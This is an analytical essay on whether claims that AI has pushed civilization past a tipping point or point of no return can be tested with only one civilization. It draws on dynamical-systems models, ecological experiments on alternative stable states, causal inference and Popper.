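# Testing AI tipping-point claims when there is only one civilization

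## Tipping points, alternative stable states and points of no return

Some writers claim that artificial intelligence will push global civilization past a tipping point from which it cannot return, and others claim that it already has. *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), an Oxford Sustainable Finance Group press release for a report on "Silicon Boundaries", is a warning about the future. *The Singularity — It's Here* (2026), an opinion column in the student newspaper The Observer, says the point has already been reached: "Well, this is it. The point of no return."

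The vocabulary of tipping points comes from mathematics and ecology. In the late nineteenth century Henri Poincaré pioneered the theory of bifurcations, the points where a small change in some condition alters how a whole system behaves. Ecologists applied the idea to lakes, reefs and grazing land in the 1970s, and climate scientists followed. The writer Malcolm Gladwell popularized "tipping point" in everyday speech, where it means roughly that a small change makes a big difference. Scientists usually mean something narrower, and most of their tests for it need either several similar systems to compare or one system that somebody can push to the threshold and back. There is only one global civilization, and nobody can return it to an earlier state. Whether anyone could test a tipping claim about it depends a good deal on which of the phrase's several quite different meanings the claimant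 intends.

### States, drivers and feedback

A *state variable* is a quantity that describes a system's condition, such as the murkiness of the water in a shallow lake. The *driver* is the outside condition that acts on the system, such as the load of nutrients washing into the lake. A claim about AI might use the share of people who can do some task unaided as its state variable and the capability of available AI as its driver.

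*Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, a 2003 review by the ecologists Scheffer and Carpenter, requires that the driver be independent of the system, or at least change slowly by comparison. Their clearest example is the Sahara, which lost its vegetation between five and six thousand years ago. The collapse may have taken a century, but the driver was a slow change in the Earth's orbit, which vegetation does not affect. AI capability is an outside driver for a single hospital, but not for civilization as a whole, because people build the systems, pay for them and could decide to stop. Capability has also lately been changing faster than most skills or institutions. One can still plot the state of civilization against AI capability, but capability depends partly on that state.

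*Self-reinforcing feedback*, also called positive feedback, is a chain of effects that enlarges the change that started it. "Positive" does not mean that the result is good. In a clear lake, water plants hold the sediment down and suppress algae, which keeps the water clear enough for plants. In a murky lake, dense algae shade the plants out, which leaves more room for algae. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) point out in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* that such a loop does not need any helpful interactions. Plants and algae harm each other, so each indirectly helps itself by suppressing the other.

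Paige and her co-authors also explain why a self-reinforcing loop does not by itself prove a tipping point. For a broad class of models, mathematicians have shown that a system without such a loop cannot have two stable states. But a loop can be too weak to produce them, because its loop gain (the further change that one unit of change causes after passing once round the loop) must exceed 1 for a change to keep growing. So a writer who describes a vicious circle between AI and society has identified something a tipping point needs but has not yet shown that there is one.

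### One equation with two resting places

The simplest system that shows the rest of the vocabulary is a single equation:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state variable, r is the driver, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues, 2021) uses this equation for one "tipping element", a part of a larger system that can tip. *Mean-field theory for double-well systems on degree-heterogeneous networks* (2022) notes that similar equations are used to model ecosystems, ocean circulation and ice sheets. The equation greatly simplifies all of these systems, but a reader can check each of its features with a pocket calculator.

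The +x term is the feedback, which pushes x away from zero more strongly the further away it is. The −x³ term is the restraint, which is weak when x is small but outweighs the feedback when x is large. The driver r adds a constant push.

When r is zero, the right-hand side is zero at x = −1, 0 and 1, so the system can rest at any of these points. If x is nudged from 1 to 1.1, its rate of change is −0.231, so it falls back. If x is nudged from 0 to 0.1, its rate of change is +0.099, so it keeps rising until it nears 1. The points at −1 and 1 are therefore stable, while the point at 0 is unstable and separates the values of x that move to −1 from those that move to 1. Two conditions that each persist under the same value of the driver are *alternative stable states*, and a system that has two of them is *bistable*. A stable state can still fluctuate. Scheffer and Carpenter note that real populations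 always do, and that "regimes" might be the better word.

Now move the driver. For every r between −0.385 and 0.385 the equation has two stable states; outside that range it has one. (The exact limit is the square root of 4/27.) Suppose somebody raises r very slowly from −0.5 to 0.5, and then lowers it just as slowly. The state goes through these values:

| Driver r | State x while r rises | State x while r falls |
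|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

As r increases, x rises slowly until it reaches about −0.58 at r = 0.385. There the lower stable state merges with the threshold that separates it from the upper one, both disappear, and x climbs to 1.15. Lowering r to 0.38, or even to zero, does not bring x back. x drops to −1.15 only when r falls below −0.385, where the upper state disappears.

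This gap between the value at which a system leaves a state and the value at which it returns is called *hysteresis*. Knowing that r = 0 is not enough to tell whether x is −1 or 1, because that also depends on the system's history.

A system can tip before the driver reaches the threshold. At r = 0, a system resting at −1 needs a push of size 1 to cross the watershed. At r = 0.3, the state has moved only to −0.79, but the watershed has moved to −0.34, so a push of 0.45 is enough. The push needed has shrunk by more than half, although the state has changed by only a fifth. Scheffer and Carpenter write that such a system looks unaltered though it has become brittle, and they warn that observers then blame the hurricane or invading species that delivered the final push. Specialists call tipping caused by such a push noise-induced tipping, and tipping caused by crossing the threshold itself bifurcation-induced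 tipping.

### What makes a change a tipping point

Definitions of a tipping point differ in substance. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), Abrams, Pereira and colleagues reviewed the literature of several disciplines and settled on three properties that a change must have. Self-reinforcing feedback must come to outweigh stabilising feedback. There must be a threshold, where a small further change in conditions brings a large response. And the new condition must persist, so that the system does not go back by itself when the driver returns to the value at which it tipped, or even somewhat below it. In the cubic equation, the +x term provides the self-reinforcing feedback, the threshold is at r = 0.385, and x stays at 1 once r is back at zero. A *tipping point*, then, is a threshold beyond which self-reinforcing feedback carries the system to a different,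 persistent condition.

The definition excludes some cases. Abrams and colleagues rule out gradual climate warming, which they say lacks the feedback, and smartphone adoption, which had network effects and lock-in but no sharp threshold. They treat Arctic sea ice as doubtful because it has the feedback, since open water absorbs more sunlight than ice does, but perhaps neither of the other two properties. Some of their classifications look shaky. They accept electric cars as a case of tipping and cite the S-shaped adoption curve as the threshold, yet smartphones spread along an S-shaped curve too. Anyone using adoption figures to settle whether the spread of AI systems has "tipped" should expect the same difficulty.

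Abrams and colleagues' account of the threshold also complicates any claim of the form "civilization tips when AI reaches level X", because most real systems have several drivers at once. A common figure for the Amazon is that large-scale dieback becomes likely once 40% of the forest is gone, but they explain that the forest might survive a 50% loss under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, and collapse at 20% under another. The threshold depends on all the drivers together, so a single number for one driver applies only while the others stay at particular values.

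Persistence matters most for claims about points of no return, but it is weaker than it sounds. Abrams and colleagues deliberately chose the word over "irreversibility", and they mean only that the system will not recover unaided. For example, a collapsed power grid stays down until engineers repair it. Their scale of persistence runs from changes people can undo fairly quickly with some coordination (leaving one messaging platform for another), through changes that are possible but expensive to undo (a polluted lake), to changes that no realistic intervention could undo (a lost ice sheet, an extinct species). All of these can count as tipping points.

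Other sources define tipping points differently. Global Tipping Points (2023), an assessment of climate and social tipping, uses a definition that allows tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in a definition that the OECD repeats, describes a threshold beyond which a system can reorganise "in an abrupt or irreversible manner", so the change need not be both. In a table, Paige and colleagues define a tipping point as a threshold for rapid transition to another stable state, but elsewhere in the same review they write that a system can tip without having several stable states.

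The word "irreversible" causes the most confusion. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) defines a change as irreversible if reversing the course of the driver does not restore the initial state. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) requires only that going back take a finite change in the driver, possibly a larger one than caused the shift. By that standard, the jump in the cubic equation is irreversible, and so is the shift in a lake that later clears up after an unusually strict clean-up. A newspaper reader will take "irreversible tipping point" to mean that the lake can never recover.

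### Sudden, bistable, final

Calling a change a "tipping point" can imply three things: that it was sudden, that the system has two stable states, and that nothing can bring the old condition back. People tend to run these claims together, but any of them can be true without the others. Climate scientists already separate two of these claims. *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment report, assesses whether each part of the climate system could change abruptly and, separately, whether the change would reverse if the warming did. It finds that the Greenland ice sheet would not change abruptly, but that the change would not reverse for millennia. The Atlantic overturning circulation, the current system that carries warm water north, could change abruptly (medium confidence), but that change would be reversible within centuries.

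Sudden change is easy to produce without two stable states. Removing the feedback from the cubic leaves dx/dt = r − x³, which has exactly one equilibrium for every r, the cube root of r. As r goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the state moves from −0.22 to 0.22, more than sixty times as far as it moves when r goes from 0.98 to 1. Reversing the change in r brings x back along exactly the same path. On a chart of x over time, this would look very much like tipping.

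Scheffer and Carpenter point out that a jump in a record does not establish alternative states because, among other reasons, the system may have responded steeply but reversibly, or the driver itself may have jumped. They add that systems of the same kind can respond differently. Depending on its depth, a lake may respond to nutrients smoothly, steeply or with full hysteresis. If the share of students who write their own essays halved in a year, the drop would fit a sudden improvement in AI as well as it would fit a fold in how schools work, and no one could tell which it was from the curve alone.

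A system can also undergo *rate-induced tipping*, in which the driver changes too fast for the system to keep up, even though it never crosses a critical level. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, study a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. The grazers thrive when plant growth speeds up slowly, but if it speeds up too fast, the plants become too tall or too poor as food, and the grazers die out even though plants are abundant. That collapse is lasting. *Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system* (2026) distinguishes a reversible form, possible even with only one stable state, in which the system makes a large excursion and then returns. During the excursion, it would be hard to know that the change was temporary.

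The second claim, that a system has two stable states, does not imply that it has passed a *point of no return*, a state from which no action still available leads back to a specified earlier condition within a specified time. Forest and savanna are the standard numerical example. According to *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025), forest gives way to savanna at about 1,500 mm of rain a year, and savanna gives way to forest at about 2,000 mm. In between, either can persist, though Paige and colleagues report that some ecologists dispute this and attribute the pattern to differences in local conditions. If the figures are right, a region that dried out and lost its forest needs 500 mm more rain a year than it had when the loss occurred. That is a large increase, but a region that gets it will slowly regain its forest.

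Crossing a threshold can be harmless if someone reverses the driver soon enough. If the driver in the cubic equation overshoots slightly, to r = 0.39, and stays there, the lower state no longer exists, but x takes about 16 units of time to rise from −0.58 to −0.21. (At r = 0, a small disturbance shrinks by half in about a third of one unit.) If someone brings r back to 0.2 during that interval, x returns to −0.88. Once x has passed −0.21, the same correction is too late, and x rises to 1.09. For their grazing model, O'Keeffe and Wieczorek map the "points of return", where reversing the trend of the driver rescues the system, and the "points of no return", where it doesn't. They also find cases in which the reversal itself causes the collapse.

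Once x has reached the upper state, it stays there if r is held at 0.2, but lowering r below −0.385 would still bring it back down. The equation doesn't determine whether people can lower r that far. If they can lower it as far as they like, the system has hysteresis but no point of no return. If they can never get r below zero, the jump is permanent. Identifying a point of no return therefore requires knowing what people can still do, as well as having a graph of the system.

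The third claim, finality, does without two stable states altogether, and extinction shows how. Let x be the size of an animal population as a fraction of what its habitat can hold, and suppose hunters kill a fixed proportion h of it per unit of time:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) − hx

For any h below 1, the population settles at 1 − h, so slightly more hunting leaves a slightly smaller population, with no jump. The equation never has two stable states. Below h = 1, zero is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, since a handful of animals would multiply. At h = 1 and above, zero is the only equilibrium. The decline is therefore gradual and, in the equation, reversible. If h falls, the population recovers along the path it came down. Once the last animal in a real forest dies, however, cutting h to zero cannot bring the population back, because the equation's recovery starts from a few surviving animals.

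One could object that absence is a second stable state. Paige and colleagues take this objection seriously, and on their account the answer depends on which disturbances one admits. If newcomers can arrive from a neighbouring valley or a zoo, absence is unstable and the loss is temporary. If none can, absence is as stable as a state can be. The mathematics is the same in both cases, which differ in whether a remnant survives outside the system. A skill that its last practitioners never passed on might be like this, depending on written records and on whether anyone is willing to relearn it.

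The claim that civilization has passed a point of no return is a claim of finality, which is stronger than a claim of suddenness or bistability. Suddenness concerns what has already happened, so a good enough record can support it. Bistability concerns how a system would behave at particular values of its driver, which is harder to show, though an experiment could in principle do so. Finality concerns every action anyone could still take, including those nobody has tried, and the claim is false if even one of them would reverse the change. Evidence of suddenness and bistability does not establish finality, because a full recovery could still be possible after a startling year in the statistics, or even in a system with a proven vicious circle and a proven threshold.

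Anyone who claims that civilization has passed a point of no return also needs to specify which condition is out of reach and the date at which it will still be out of reach. The condition could be, for example, the 2019 share of adults who can write a page of argument unaided. Without these details the claim is trivially true, because no society can return to exactly the condition it was in last year, with or without AI.

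## Why one global civilization cannot meet the standard tests

Ecologists insist on experiments to test the bistability part of a tipping claim because records can mislead. A survey of many patches of a bistable system should find two distinct kinds with few in between, but a steep, reversible response can produce the same pattern. It can also be mistaken for a jump. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, point out that a slow cycle can also mislead. For example, oceanographers once reported abrupt shifts in the northern Pacific in 1977 and 1989, but longer records suggest that these were turns in a regular cycle.

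### Four experiments

Schröder and colleagues searched the literature for experiments that could settle whether a system has two stable states. They recognised four kinds.

In a *test for discontinuity*, the experimenter slowly raises the driver until the system jumps, then slowly lowers it. A bistable system will show hysteresis, as the cubic equation does. The driver has to change much more slowly than the system responds, or the experimenter may mistake a lag for a second state. The experimenter also has to use the same system throughout, rather than setting one tank to a high nutrient level and another to a low one.

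In a *test for non-recovery*, the experimenter holds the driver constant, disturbs the system's state once, and waits to see whether it recovers. A bistable system will not recover if the disturbance pushes it across the boundary between its two states. After geese had grazed an Arctic salt marsh bare, ecologists fenced them out, but the plants had still not returned thirteen years later.

A *test for divergence* needs several copies of the system under the same conditions. The experimenter starts them in different states and sees whether they end up alike. For instance, tanks that start with different proportions of floating and submerged plants can end up dominated by different plants.

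In a *test for random divergence*, the experimenter gives identical copies the same treatment and looks for differences that only chance could have produced. In such tests, laboratory populations of flour beetles have settled into either of two population cycles.

The table gives the results of the 35 experiments in the review. "Passed" means the experiment showed two stable states, "failed" means it showed there were not two, and "unfit" means it was inconclusive, usually because it was too short. The last column lists what is missing when the system is global civilization and the driver is AI.

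| Test | Passed | Failed | Unfit | Missing for global civilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 1 | 0 | 1 | The second half, in which somebody lowers the driver |
| Non-recovery | 3 | 5 | 7 | A disturbance that ends, a driver that holds still, and time to wait |
| Divergence | 6 | 2 | 5 | A second civilization that starts in a different state |
| Random divergence | 3 | 1 | 1 | A second civilization that starts in the same state |
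| All | 13 | 8 | 14 | |

Ecologists found two stable states in about three in five of the conclusive experiments. The result was positive in 10 of 12 laboratory experiments but only 3 of 9 field experiments. Only two experiments tested whole ecosystems, both shallow lakes from which people had removed fish, and neither was positive. The single conclusive test for discontinuity used baker's yeast. The experimenters varied the rate at which fresh nutrient solution flowed through the culture and found that, at the same flow rate, the culture could either hold steady or oscillate, depending on its history.

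Vermaat and De Roos (2008), the second of whom also co-wrote the review, were sceptical of its tally. In *Modellen zeggen niet alles* ("Models don't say everything"), a Dutch commentary on landscape ecology, they calculated that a split of 13 to 8 would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time if positive and negative results were equally likely. They found this unimpressive because many of the researchers had gone looking for bistability. A sign test is an odd tool here, since one sound positive result is enough to show that bistability occurs. But the tally gives no reason to presume bistability in any particular system, and Schröder and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims it. Civilization also resembles the field more than the laboratory, and the review could not settle whether bistability is rarer in the field or only harder to detect there.

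### What counts as the same place, and as long enough

These tests are strict largely because of an argument among marine biologists in the 1980s. *Multiple "stable" states and the conservation of marine ecosystems* (Knowlton, 2004) describes how Connell and Sousa reviewed the supposed examples of alternative stable states of their day and rejected them. Some compared places with different physical conditions. In others, the researchers hadn't watched for long enough, or the new state lasted only as long as people kept up the disturbance that had caused it. Connell and Sousa wanted the alternative communities to occupy the same site, to replace themselves over generations, and to result from a short disturbance of a size that occurs in nature. Peterson added that organisms can themselves cause the physical differences between sites. Ghost shrimp prefer coarse sediment, but their burrowing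 also makes sediment coarser, so a physical difference between two sites doesn't rule out alternative states.

Connell and Sousa's objection to disturbances that never end applies directly to AI. Suppose people's unaided writing declines and stays poor for ten years while everybody keeps using AI to write. We would expect the same lasting decline if writing skill simply depended on how much people currently use AI.

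The rule about self-replacement sets a minimum length for the experiment. Schröder and colleagues accepted a state as stable only if it had lasted for one complete turnover, meaning that every individual present at the start had died and been replaced by a successor. They cite a comparison of two areas of grassland that cattle had turned to shrub and were then kept out of. One area was still shrub after 20 years, and a researcher who stopped there might have reported a second stable state. In the other, the grass had come back after 39 years.

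A complete turnover of a human population takes about a lifetime. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots have been widely available for around a twentieth of that time. One could reasonably apply the rule to institutions instead of people. A secondary school replaces all its pupils in five to seven years, so a claim about schools could meet the time requirement before 2030, though a claim about what adults in general can do could not.

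Non-recovery seems the most feasible of the standard tests, because global disturbances happen and end. The Covid-19 pandemic closed most of the world's schools in 2020, and they later reopened. But the test also requires the driver to stay constant while the system recovers or fails to, and capable chatbots arrived less than three years after the closures began. If pupils' reading is still below its 2019 level, the closures may have tipped schools into a worse state, AI may be holding reading down, or recovery may just be slow.

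### The argument, premise by premise

These difficulties add up to a general argument that nobody can directly demonstrate that AI has tipped civilization past a point of no return:

1. To show that a system is bistable, one has to see different states under the same value of the driver.
2. Seeing that takes either several like systems or one system that somebody can drive there and back.
3. There is one global civilization.
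4. If the claim is true, nobody can drive civilization back.
5. So nobody can demonstrate the claim directly.

Nobody can observe the same unit, such as a person or a plot of land, both with and without a treatment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". *Problem of causal inference*, by van Buuren, gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who has the standard treatment and lives for another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but nobody will ever observe that. The usual remedy is to give different treatments to different groups of patients and compare the averages, which is impossible with only one civilization.

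Yet doctors do run trials on single patients. The patient takes a drug for some weeks, then a placebo, then the drug again, often without knowing which is which, and the doctor compares the periods. One patient is enough because the drug's effect wears off once the doctor withdraws it. So researchers can learn about cause and effect from one system, provided it can be changed and then returned to its earlier state, as the argument's second premise allows.

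Holland explains that this kind of inference assumes that the response to a treatment does not depend on when one measures it ("temporal stability") and that an earlier exposure does not alter the later response ("causal transience"). In his example, flicking a switch on and off convinces us that it controls a light, but it would not if the light had been going on and off by itself beforehand. Temporal stability is hard to assume for a civilization over any period in which AI has changed much. Causal transience is a bigger problem, because the claim that AI has taken civilization past a point of no return implies that the effect of the exposure will not wear off. Single-patient trials depend on effects that do wear off, which is why they cannot be used to test treatments such as removing the appendix.

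A change that doesn't wear off is not enough on its own to show a discontinuity, because something else may have caused it. Suppose a patient takes a drug for a month, stops, and is still different a year later. She has been in two different states while off the drug, which is the pattern a test for discontinuity looks for. But she is also a year older, and her illness may have progressed by itself. In an ordinary single-patient trial, the doctor guards against this by switching the drug on and off several times. If the change never wears off, the doctor gets only one switch and has to argue about whether something else that happened in the meantime caused the change.

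There is only one global civilization, but how much this hinders testing depends on the scope of the claim. The problem is worst for claims about civilization as a whole. For narrower claims, such as that AI has tipped secondary schools, researchers can compare schools, firms or countries, although these copy one another and use the same few AI systems.

The weakest premise is that nobody can drive civilization back if the claim is true. This could mean that nobody can lower the driver, since copies of capable models sit on private machines all over the world and no government could be sure of deleting them. It could also mean that people can lower the driver but the state of civilization would not follow. For example, schools might keep AI out entirely and find five years later that pupils still could not write an essay. The schools would then have carried out the second half of a test for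 discontinuity. Schröder and colleagues hold that an experimenter need not complete the loop, because it is enough to show that the system fails to return when the driver goes back past the value at which it jumped. So a claimant who thinks the damage would outlast a withdrawal of AI can propose a test, although, as with the patient, it would yield a single comparison.

The argument therefore holds only for claims in which the driver itself cannot fall. Such claims don't need bistability. If AI capability can't fall and people's unaided skill depends on it, the skill will not return, whether or not the system has a second stable state. This is easier to argue than a tipping point, and it requires different evidence, about whether anyone can restrict AI and how closely skill follows its use.

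Even where the argument holds, it is not evidence that the claim is false. Schröder and colleagues make the same point about large natural systems. They see no reason to think these are less prone to alternative states than small ones merely because nobody can experiment on them. The claim would still be refuted if AI use fell back to its 2021 level and unaided skill recovered too.

### One history, two models

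We can learn little from one upward run of the driver. In the cubic system, for example, x jumps at r = 0.385 when r rises slowly from −0.2 to 0.5.

Now build a second system with exactly one resting place for every r. Let f(r) be the path that x followed in the cubic system while r was rising, except that a steep but unbroken line, between r = 0.385 and r = 0.386, joins the two ends of the jump. Then let the second system obey

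dx/dt = f(r) − x

so that x always heads for f(r), from above or below. It has no self-reinforcing feedback, no second stable state and no hysteresis. It is simply very sensitive to r in one narrow range. If the driver rises and then falls, and moves slowly throughout, the two systems behave like this:

| Driver r | Cubic system | Steep, reversible system |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| 0.2 (rising) | −0.88 | −0.88 |
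| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 (falling) | 1.09 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The two systems are identical in the first three rows, and more decimal places or more frequent measurements would not separate them, except in the narrow range where the second system climbs. Otherwise, they differ only when r falls. Anyone can build a reversible twin of this kind for any system whose driver has only ever risen, as AI capability has so far, because building the twin requires only the path that the system took.

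Pushing the state instead of the driver would not help at this stage, because at r = 0.5 the cubic system also has only one stable state, and both systems settle back to 1.19 after any push. An experimenter could have told them apart earlier, when r was 0.2 on the way up. A push of 0.7 would then have moved x from −0.88 to −0.18, and the cubic system would have gone on to 1.09 while its twin returned to −0.88. Schröder and colleagues therefore warn that tests for non-recovery and divergence reveal two states only if the experimenter runs them in the range of the driver where both exist. A claim that civilization is already far beyond its threshold thus implies that the best time for this kind of test has passed.

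The jump fits both systems, but statisticians also look for hints of an approaching threshold in the fluctuations before a jump, and such hints might favour one system over the other.

Something close to this happened in the Caribbean, where a disease in the early 1980s typically killed more than 95% of the sea urchin *Diadema antillarum* across most of its range. Knowlton reports little sign of recovery for about two decades, which surprised biologists because an urchin releases a million eggs a month and the disease had largely not come back. She gives two possible explanations. The survivors may have been so far apart that most eggs went unfertilised, leaving the population stuck below a threshold. Or the population may have been recovering all along, at first too slowly to measure. She thinks scientists may never have the data to decide between them.

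Knowlton also doubts that conservationists need to decide whether a changed state is permanent. A feedback that delays recovery for decades harms people whether or not the new state would last forever. The same is true of much of what worries people about AI. A parent whose child leaves school unable to write will get little comfort from learning that the system could recover in forty years. Knowing that recovery would be slow may therefore often be enough for policy, but it doesn't show that civilization cannot return to its earlier state.

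### Popper on unique processes

The philosopher Karl Popper made an earlier version of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was criticizing historicists, thinkers such as Marx who, on his reading, believed that history follows laws of development from which one can predict where society must be heading. In the main passage, reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper calls the evolution of human society "a unique historical process" and says that a description of it is "only a single historical statement". He argues that observing one case may suggest a law, and the law may be true, but scientists cannot take it seriously until they have tested it on new instances. However carefully we watch a single caterpillar, we cannot learn from it that it will become a butterfly, which naturalists know because they have seen what happened to others.

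The claim that AI has pushed civilization past a tipping point is a singular statement, a statement about one particular case. Historians establish such statements all the time. But this one also includes a prediction about what would happen if the driver came back down, and a prediction needs a generalization to support it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper separated conditional predictions (if X happens, Y will happen), which he thought typical of science, from unconditional prophecies (Y will happen). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent, and Popper thought modern society was none of these. Astronomers have only one solar system to study, but they do not need a second because its motions repeat. The arrival of AI does not repeat every few years, which makes a single civilization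 much harder to study.

He also argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge, since predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. This is a serious problem for the claim that no action will ever bring back an earlier condition, because that claim covers remedies nobody has thought of yet. The problem is smaller for a claim with a near date. Someone who says that adults' unaided writing cannot return to its 2019 level by 2030 has to rule out only remedies that could be invented and put to use in a few years.

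One reply to Popper's argument is that a prediction about a unique system can rest on laws tested on other things. Popper himself accepted that a unique process follows causal laws, such as those of mechanics and heredity. In his example of a causal explanation, a thread that can carry one pound breaks when somebody hangs two pounds on it. We can predict this without first breaking that thread if we know the facts about the thread and the weight, and a law about threads of that kind, which people can test on other threads. Climate scientists treat the Greenland ice sheet in much the same way. There is only one, and nobody has melted and regrown it in an experiment, but ice melts and flows by the same physics on any glacier. Likewise, a claim about civilization could rest on laws about its parts. There are billions of people, and psychologists can measure how fast a person loses a skill after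 giving up practice and how long it takes to relearn. Hudelson (1980) goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and contends that Popper never showed that there cannot be laws of social development, or that we cannot know them.

I think the reply succeeds against the idea that a unique system is beyond the reach of science.

Knowing laws about the parts gives less support to any particular tipping claim, because those laws do not by themselves show how the parts combine. Schröder and colleagues make this objection to ecologists who infer from one self-reinforcing feedback that a whole community has two stable states, since other feedbacks may outweigh it.

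Suppose experiments establish beyond doubt that people who lean on AI write worse without it, and that people who write worse lean on AI more. Together, these two laws about individuals make a vicious circle. But as good unaided writers become scarce, employers may pay more for them, which may lead more people to practise. The strength of that incentive depends on wages, schools and what AI can do by then, and no experiment on individual writers will measure it. Physicists can add up the forces on an ice sheet because they have a fairly complete list of them. Nobody has such a list for civilization, and the forces nobody has thought of are the ones most likely to determine whether the vicious circle takes hold.

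## What a single history can show

The argument so far treats civilization's history as one case. One objection is that a single system can provide many observations. Statisticians have recorded output, prices and school results year after year, and a doctor with one patient can compare this month's blood pressure with last month's. If a long record of one system contains its own comparisons, perhaps testing a tipping-point claim doesn't require a second civilization or a way to restore the first.

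The objection is partly right. A good record can show that a system has tipped, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a system will tip later or could return to its earlier state.

### A test that needs only one record

Börner and Dijkstra, climate researchers at Utrecht University, have designed a test for this situation. Their June 2026 preprint, *To tip or not to tip*, proposes looking for a tipping *event* instead of a tipping point, because a record rarely reveals where a threshold lies. They define the event as a lasting transition that is out of proportion to its driver and produced by a self-reinforcing feedback. They deliberately do not require abruptness, irreversibility or alternative stable states.

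The test starts from two series covering the same years, one for the state variable and one for the driver. The researcher marks off the stretch in which something seems to have changed, which leaves a period before it and a period after it. Then she fits a null model, a description of how the system would behave if it could not tip:

m dx/dt = −(x − x*) + βF(t)

Here F is the driver, x* is the resting value of the state x when F is zero, and β is how far that resting value moves per unit of F. The constant m is the system's inertia, which determines how slowly x approaches its resting value. Because the resting value moves in proportion to F, x can lag behind it but cannot undergo runaway change.

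The *residual* is the gap between the measured state and the null model's prediction. Börner and Dijkstra conclude that the system tipped only if the residual is negligible before the transition, grows during it and stays large afterwards. The same kind of model, with new values for its constants, must also fit the period after the transition, and that period must last at least as long as the transition. Finally, a particular self-reinforcing feedback must explain how much and how fast the residual grew.

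The cubic equation is a convenient test case. If r rises slowly enough, inertia has little effect and the null model reduces to a straight line. The line x = −1 + 0.5r fits the early part of the record.

| Driver r | State x | Null model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.09 | −1.10 | 0.01 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | −0.75 | 1.94 |
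| 0.6 | 1.22 | −0.70 | 1.92 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | −0.65 | 1.90 |

The line is off by a few hundredths before the jump and by about 1.9 from then on. A new line, x = 1.19 + 0.31(r − 0.5), fits the last three rows to two decimal places, so the system has settled into a new regime.

But the steep, reversible twin of the cubic system would produce the same table, since it follows the same path as long as r rises. It would pass every part of the test that depends on the two series. It would fail only the requirement to name the feedback, because it has none. Learning that takes separate knowledge of how the system works, which the table doesn't provide.

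Börner and Dijkstra tried the test on a simple simulated system that can tip in several ways. For each way, they compared a run that tipped with one that did not. In one pair, the driver climbed to the same final level over a fifth of the running time in one run and a seventh in the other, and only the faster climb tipped the system. In another pair, the driver overshot and then fell back. The residual rose in both runs, then died away in the one that recovered and stayed high in the one that tipped. The test distinguished the two outcomes in every pair.

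Testing for a tipping point would be harder in civilization than in these simulations, where the researchers fitted the null model to the run that did not tip and used it to judge the run that did. Civilization has only one history, so the null model has to come from the years before the transition, and those years are informative only if the driver changed during them. For most people, the driver here, the capability of available AI, barely changed until late 2022.

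Suppose r in the cubic equation had stayed at 0 for years and then jumped to 0.5. The record would show x at −1 before the jump and at 1.19 after it, and a null model with β of about 4.4 would fit both periods exactly. No one could tell from this record whether the system had passed a tipping point or was just sensitive to the driver.

The choice of null model also matters. In simulations of the Atlantic circulation, one null model sorted the runs correctly, but another, which allowed only for shorter oscillations, did not. Börner and Dijkstra leave to future work how their definition applies to systems that adapt, such as societies and their technology.

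Passing the test would not show that a change is irreversible either. Börner and Dijkstra accept that some tipping events reverse, and they note that nobody can verify irreversibility without reversing the driver. Even after the driver is reversed, inertia can make a system that cannot tip look stuck. In a null model with an inertia of ten years, holding the driver at 1 for ten years raises the state to 0.63, and five years after the driver drops to zero the state is still at 0.38. Schools that kept AI out for five years and saw little recovery would have to rule out this kind of slowness before calling the damage permanent.

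The test also works only in hindsight. If some effect of AI began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and stopped growing today, the transition would have taken four years, and the test could not give a result until the end of 2030 at the earliest. If the effect is still growing, the waiting period has not begun.

### Histories that repeat

Some unique systems have tipped many times, which makes a single record far more useful. Greenland ice cores preserve traces of local temperature over more than 100,000 years. They show about 25 episodes from the last ice age, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events, in which Greenland warmed by 5 to 16 °C, typically within decades, and then cooled over centuries or longer. Although there is only one North Atlantic, scientists can use this record to work out how long the warm spells usually lasted. They can also propose a warning sign based on some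 events and test it on the others.

In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen searched the ice record for signs that the climate had been losing stability before the repeated warmings. They found none and concluded that chance fluctuations had probably triggered them. Niklas Boers later found such signs before several of the warmings in a higher-resolution record. Neither side could have made much of a case from a single event.

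The sign they were looking for is *critical slowing down*, and the cubic equation shows how it works. A small disturbance takes 0.35 units of time to shrink by half at r = 0, 0.8 at r = 0.3, and 3.7 at r = 0.38, just short of the threshold. As recovery slows, the system wanders further from its resting state and each measurement becomes more like the previous one. A statistician can look for both effects in the fluctuations before the system tips.

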